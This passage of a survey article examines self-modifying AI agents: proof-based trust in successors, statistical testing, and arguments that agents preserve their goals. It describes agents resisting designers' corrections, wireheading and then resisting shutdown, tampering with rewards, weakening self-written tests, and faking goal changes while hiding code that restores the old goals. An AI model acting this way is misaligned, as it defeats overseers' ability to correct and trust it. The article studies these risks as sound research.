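Demski and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 assumes a great deal. The agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, even though it doesn't know what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The translator may be sure that her later self will choose the best translation she can find, but unsure whether any good translation exists. The theorem also covers only changes that set a single later action, whereas a real rewrite could change many.

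### Proof and statistical evidence

One objection to this research is that real agents rarely act on proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that proofs about the world depend on assumptions about how likely various observations are and how reliable the agent's memory is. If those assumptions are arbitrary, a proof based on them is no more trustworthy than a statistical calculation. If an agent proves that its successor is safe, but there is a 1% chance that the agent's model of the world is badly wrong, the proof alone can't justify more than 99% confidence in the successor's safety.

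According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but proofs were the best model of abstract reasoning then available. Fallenstein and Soares argue that proof is a natural tool for checking computer code, even if it is a poor one for predicting the physical world. People already use formal methods for some software that has to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots. The button paradox also appears in probabilistic systems, which suggests that the difficulties don't come only from formal logic.

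Some critics find that paradox unconvincing because it needs an endless future. Commenters on the post about reflective oracles asked whether such procrastination could happen in a finite world, and why anyone should expect good decisions in infinite ones. This objection is fair if the paradox is meant to predict what machines will do. It is weaker against the Löbian obstacle, which can prevent an agent from approving even one rewrite.

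Statistical evidence may be enough for a single change but not for a long series. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious damage, an agent that makes 1,000 rewrites has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it. To raise this to 99%, the agent would need to reduce the risk per rewrite to about 1 in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is that low would take about 300,000 tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the successor will face, which is hard if the successor will be able to do things its predecessor could not.

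Choosing the successor with the best test results introduces another error. Suppose the candidates' quality and the tests' errors are both normally distributed, with equal variance. A candidate that scores 4 points above average is then likely to be only about 2 points better than average. The original agent can correct for this if it knows how imprecise the tests are. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out extra conditions that a selection process must meet before a proposed successor's score counts as evidence that it will do better in use.

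Lu also distinguishes getting better at finding acceptable solutions from being able to solve more kinds of task. In 36,864 paired runs of a program that repairs simple logical programs, giving it examples of its errors reduced the number of checks it needed but didn't increase the range of tasks it could complete. So a higher success rate needn't mean a successor can handle problems its predecessor couldn't.

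Letting the agent write its own tests makes the evidence weaker still. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents revised their strategies and their tests over several rounds. Weaker agents often found a useful strategy and then spoiled it, while keeping easy tests they could still pass. Stronger agents were more stable but could misjudge how well they would do when conditions changed. Requiring the tests to become harder didn't reliably solve the problem. The paper concludes that reliable self-improvement needs an outside check that the agent can't write, see or directly optimise for.

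A fixed outside check might also make the Löbian obstacle less important. A comment on the forum post *seeking collaborators* raises the question of whether researchers could keep the top level of a learning system fixed while the rest becomes much more capable. The system would then not have to approve changes to its own standard for approving changes. But this works only while the fixed part can judge what the improved part proposes.

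Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends this to agents that test changes before making them, showing that any reliable computable test must be overly conservative. Given these limits, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an agent give up on exact verification and seek only approximate trust in its successor over a limited period. Limiting the period also rules out endless procrastination, but the agent will have to decide again whether to trust its successor when the period ends.

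## When an agent can change its own policy or goals

The translator can influence her later tastes by choosing where to live or what to work on, but she can't select new ones directly, as a machine that can rewrite its own program might. Changing its policy or utility function would then be one more option at each choice node, and the machine would have to evaluate it like any other. It may trust a successor's reasoning completely and still have to decide what goals that successor should have.

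### The argument for preserving goals

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the same paper, summarizes the argument. When a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A more efficient algorithm will improve its future results, but even a subtle change in its goals could make it behave badly for its entire future, judged by its current goals.

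Suppose an agent that loves books could acquire the goal of burning them. After the change, it would be satisfied to see them burned. But it has to decide while it still loves books, so it refuses. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

The translator would reason the same way about a pill that made her prefer free evenings to a careful translation. After taking it, she would value Shortcut at 7 and choose it. But the pill would lower the value of the novel from 10 to 2 by her present utility function. She can refuse the pill, whereas in the earlier case she could only predict a change like this and plan around it.

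The argument assumes that the agent foresees how the change will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed what happens when either assumption fails.

### Two models of self-modification

In the usual model of a learning agent, actions affect only the environment. Everitt and colleagues divide each action into a world action, such as a chess move, and a modification. In their policy modification model, the agent uses the modification to choose the policy it will follow for its next action. In their utility modification model, it chooses its next utility function, and its later self acts optimally according to that function. An agent that wants to stay the same chooses the policy or utility function it already has.

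An agent can change its policy by accident, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count as changing the policy. The cliff walker described earlier changes its route as it gains experience, but it follows a single policy throughout, because a policy takes into account the agent's whole history, including that experience.

The two models are nearly equivalent. Any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to following that policy. An agent that can choose any utility function can therefore bring about any later behaviour. But a new utility function can also change how the agent scores the results, which matters for one of the value functions below.

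Both models let the agent make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but it makes a reassuring result stronger. If an agent with unlimited power over itself makes no harmful changes, limiting that power won't give it a reason to make them.

### Three value functions

Let u be the agent's present utility function and π its present policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones that its modification selects. If h′ is the history after the next observation, the agent can value an action in three ways:

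Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′)]

E is the expected value over possible observations, γ is the discount factor, and V applies the same rule to later steps. The ignorant and realistic agents score all later steps with u, while the hedonistic agent scores each one with the utility function it will have selected by then.

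The ignorant agent is a naive planner because it expects to keep following its current policy even if it modifies itself. The realistic agent is a sophisticated planner that predicts its later self's choices and can also change that self. The hedonistic agent evaluates outcomes only by its later selves' preferences, whereas Pettigrew's averaging would give those preferences only part of the weight.

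Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. After each move, it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function is this reward. The designer wants it to look for good moves. But the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it send a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The agent earns an average of 0.6 per step while it is trying to win, and would earn 0.1 if it stopped caring. The table gives the values from the next step onwards.

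| Value function | Scores the future by | Expects moves from | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of sending the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Hedonistic | Later utility functions | Present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Realistic | Present utility function | Policy after the change | 6 | 1 |

The ignorant agent is indifferent to sending the command because it expects to play as well as ever afterward, so it may send it by chance and end up with a future worth 1. The hedonistic agent sends the command because no other option could score higher, and would do so even if it correctly predicted how badly it would then play. The realistic agent foresees that it would lose interest in winning, so it leaves its utility function unchanged.

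Everitt and colleagues consider the hedonistic agent the most dangerous. Once it has changed its utility function, it may care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which would make it hard to stop. Or it might become indifferent to being switched off. They leave open what would determine which happens.

The realistic agent might still cheat without changing its utility function. Its utility is the reward it receives, so it could tamper with the chess program to make the program send a reward of 1 after every move. Omohundro discusses a similar robot that tries to maximise a count of games won, stored in an internal register, and can do so by increasing the count directly. He proposes defining utility in terms of what should happen in the world.

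### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues concerns realistic agents and makes two assumptions. The agent's first policy must be optimal by the realistic value function. Its beliefs and its utility function must also be independent of modifications, meaning that they depend on world actions and observations but not on which modifications the agent has made. If so, then at every step t,

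Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here Q₁ is the realistic value by the agent's original utility function, π₁ is its first policy and π_t is the policy it has at step t. However often the agent has rewritten itself, its current policy chooses an action as good as the one its first policy would have chosen. The proof goes forward one step at a time:

1. The first policy chooses an optimal action.
2. Suppose that the policy at some later step also does. That action includes the choice of the next policy.
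3. If the next policy would choose worse than the first one after some possible observation, the agent could have selected the first policy instead. It would have done at least as well after every observation and better after that one.
4. The action in step 2 would then not have been optimal. The next policy must therefore choose an optimal action too.

Independence matters in step 3 because, without it, going back to the first policy might itself change what the agent observes or how it scores the outcome.

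The theorem allows harmless modifications. An agent could replace its program with a faster one that makes the same moves, or choose at random between two equally good policies. Hibbard had shown in 2012 only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that no optimal policy of a realistic agent makes a harmful change. The policy an agent switches to may still handle some situations badly if the agent will never reach them, since those situations don't affect the value of selecting that policy.

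A realistic agent protects whatever utility function it starts with, so if its designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove a rule that makes it occasionally act at random, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. Self-AIXI could therefore lose the random moves that would help it discover its own abilities.

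The agent must also know which of its actions will modify it, and how. Everitt and colleagues list this as an assumption to relax in later work. An agent that had to experiment to learn the effects of rewriting itself might make a harmful change before it knew the change was harmful.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect optimisation. Their agent's first choice may fall short of the best one by up to ε in expected discounted utility, counting everything that follows from it. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. They proved that by step t, the agent's expected loss from then on, compared with the best it could do, is at most the smaller of

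ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ)

To see why, suppose the loss from step t onwards is δ. Discounted to the first step, this loss is γ^(t−1)·δ. The first choice leads to a total loss of at most ε, so δ can't exceed ε/γ^(t−1). δ also can't exceed 1/(1−γ), the maximum possible utility.

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the bound starts at 0.01 and doubles about every seven steps. It reaches its cap of 10 at step 67, when the agent may be losing everything. Heavier discounting makes the bound grow faster. With γ at 0.5, the cap is 2, and the bound reaches it at step 9.

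An example in the same paper shows that such losses are possible. At each step, the agent can take a good action worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. With the figures above, suppose it takes the good action for 66 steps, selecting a slightly different policy each time, and the bad action forever after. The loss is the full 10 when valued at step 67, but only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, when discounted to the first step, so the first choice is within the permitted 0.01.

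An agent may accept a modification with a serious flaw if the flaw matters only after an unlikely event, just as it may if the flaw matters only in the distant future. Suppose a modification would ruin the agent's later choices and cause a loss of 9, but only after an observation with a probability of 0.001. The expected loss is 0.009, so the agent may accept the modification. If it then makes the observation, it loses 9 immediately. The bound therefore applies to the average over possible histories, and an agent can do far worse in a particular one.

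Tětek and colleagues compare these errors of choice with errors of knowledge, where an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function or beliefs are slightly wrong. The table shows the greatest possible loss from each step onwards, again with γ at 0.9. The error is 0.01 in every row, but depending on the row it is the total shortfall of the first choice, the error in the utility of each step, or the error in the probability of any set of next observations.

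| Kind of error | Step 1 | Step 30 | Step 50 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Errors of knowledge can be serious from the start, but they don't grow. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function uses that function to judge every proposed successor. Because the agent chooses perfectly, the theorem applies, and no later version does worse by that function, which remains only as wrong as it was. The same is true if the agent discounts the future too heavily.

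An agent that chooses imperfectly has no such safeguard. It can select a successor with a flaw that will matter only much later, because the flaw is currently no larger than ε. By the time the flaw matters, the agent that might have corrected it is gone, and its successor chooses badly and may select an even worse replacement.

The growth arises partly because the bound limits only the first version's errors. Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent that can't modify itself stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, so its losses never grow. But a policy that took the good action for 66 steps and then the bad one would look just as acceptable at the start, without any self-modification. The danger in self-modification is that even an agent that was reliably competent in every situation it might have faced can lose that competence.

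How much the decline matters also depends on why the agent discounts. If later utility really is less important, the whole decline is a loss of at most ε, measured from the first step, and there is little reason to worry. If the designers added discounting only to make planning easier, they may care as much about step 67 as about step 1. Over a fixed number of steps without discounting, the proof would limit the expected loss from any step onwards to ε, because a late loss would count in full when measured from the first step.

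A worst-case bound shows what designers can't guarantee, but it doesn't show that a typical imperfect agent will deteriorate. The example that comes closest to the bound puts all the errors where they do the most harm. Ordinary errors might be scattered, or later versions might notice and repair them. Tětek and colleagues leave out correction by human operators, and they call for a full probabilistic analysis. They also ask whether an agent that knew how imprecise its choices were would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge might not help, since the agent could make errors of the same size when reasoning about it.

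### When a change of goals serves present goals

Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time during which its stored utility function is zero. The agent might save memory by deleting a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge and reveal this to an opponent, so that the opponent believes its threats. Omohundro credits this last idea to Carl Shulman and finds it the most interesting.

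None of these cases contradicts the theorem, because each breaks the assumption of independence. Modification directly changes the utility the self-referring agent gets. A modification that saves memory or frightens an opponent changes what will happen in the world. The realistic value function still applies here, and the change can have the highest value under it.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, examine how other agents' reactions can give a machine reason to change its utility function. They argue that in most cases a machine will want to do this only if it expects the change to bring better results by its old function, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its utility function.

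Suppose Alice's help is worth 10 to a machine, and the machine promises her a reward that would lower its utility by 3. Once she has helped, it would do better to withhold the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the machine gets 0. But it could first change its utility function so that breaking the promise would lower its utility by 5. If Alice can see the change, she helps because she knows the machine will give her the reward. The machine then gets 7 by its original utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly mentions an agent that modifies itself to always honour contracts because this makes deals easier.

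The machine faces the same problem as the farmer who wanted help with his harvest. A resolute machine could keep its promise without changing its goals, provided that Alice could recognise that it was resolute. If the machine instead changes its utility function, it doesn't need to be resolute, because its later self will want to pay.

A reputation for honesty might also persuade Alice, but Miller and colleagues point out that self-modification weakens reputations. A machine that breaks a promise can later rewrite itself to regain people's trust, so it has less to lose. And once others know it could make itself honest, they may take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

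Always being honest can be a disadvantage too. In another of their examples, a machine defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields if unsure. If the machine can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. Suppose being left alone is worth 10, a raid 8 and destruction 0. A machine that can't lie gets 5 on average, while one that everyone knows can lie gets 8.

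In a negotiation over $100, a machine that makes itself hate receiving less than $80 may get $80, but two such machines negotiating with each other will get nothing. A machine may also discourage blackmail by making itself hate giving in, although it then has to distinguish blackmail from an ordinary request for payment. A machine that wants paperclips and expects to meet enemies might even make itself hate green paperclips, so that enemies trying to harm it would produce them and serve its original goal.

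Other agents can force an agent to change its goals, as well as reward it for doing so. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI, which orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser should obey if that will lead to more paperclips. "Rational agents have universal drives" suggests that a defeated system would rather keep only some of its goals than be destroyed, and that a very poor one might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

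A series of such bargains can defeat an agent's original goal, even if each one looks good when the agent makes it. In a story by Miller and colleagues, one machine's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful machine that values thumbtacks and wants to eliminate paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Suppose war would leave 4 units of each product, while surrender would leave 20 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Their shared function values war at 4 and surrender at 10, so they surrender. The first machine's original function would have favored war, valuing it at 4 and surrender at 0.

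The first machine could have protected itself by adding a condition to the alliance that its new self must never change goals again unless the change is also better by its original utility function. Miller and colleagues think a machine might add such a condition at every change, so that each new utility function had to satisfy all the old ones. But this would make the machine a less attractive ally, because the thumbtack maximiser wants a partner that will keep valuing thumbtacks and may not trust one that still judges changes by its old goal of making paperclips.

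Others may also doubt that the change is real, because a machine would serve its old goals better still if it could pretend to change, or hide a program that would later restore them. A machine with new goals wouldn't want the old ones restored, so it would have to search its own code for anything its earlier self had hidden there. Potential allies would demand evidence that is hard to fake, which gives the machine a reason to make its code easier to read.

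How far a machine changes its goals to influence others depends on how much competition it faces. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to please them and can keep its goals. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues imagine many machines with the same technology, all struggling to survive and unable to agree on limits. Each could gain a slight advantage by giving more weight to being a good ally or a frightening enemy, and could keep doing so until little remained of its original goals. This conclusion follows from very strong assumptions about competition, and Miller and colleagues are unsure whether the machines could avoid this outcome by cooperating.

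### Whether rationality requires goal preservation

Some philosophers reject the argument for goal preservation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the necessary means to any goal it has at the time. Before the agent abandons the goal, it hasn't yet failed to pursue it, and afterward it no longer needs the means. On this view, the agent may be behaving oddly, but it is never instrumentally irrational.

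A defender of Omohundro can reply that the agent still has its goal when it chooses to abandon it. If the agent wants as many paperclips as possible over the whole future and can foresee that the change will lead to fewer, it is choosing a worse option by its present utility function. The realistic value function includes this loss when the agent chooses. The reply is weaker if rationality requires only taking the means to whatever goals one has at the time. It fails for an agent that cares only about the current step, since that agent doesn't care what its later self does.

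In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one of the paper's defenders considers an agent that believes a certain result would be morally wrong. This agent might have a reason not to acquire goals that would lead it to cause that result. But this reason comes from morality, and the argument for goal preservation is supposed to work for any final goal, whatever the truth about morality.

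In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what instrumental rationality favours when an agent's desires are chosen at random. He finds a bias towards preserving desires, which supports Omohundro's conclusion, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. A bias is a weaker result than a universal drive, because some agents may have desires that favour a change.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in the related argument that AI systems will try to preserve themselves. Self-preservation may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve all of them taken together. The argument for goal preservation can have the same gap. If the book lover also wants to live peacefully with neighbours who will accept it only if it cares less about books, keeping its love of books intact may not be the best way to get what it wants overall.
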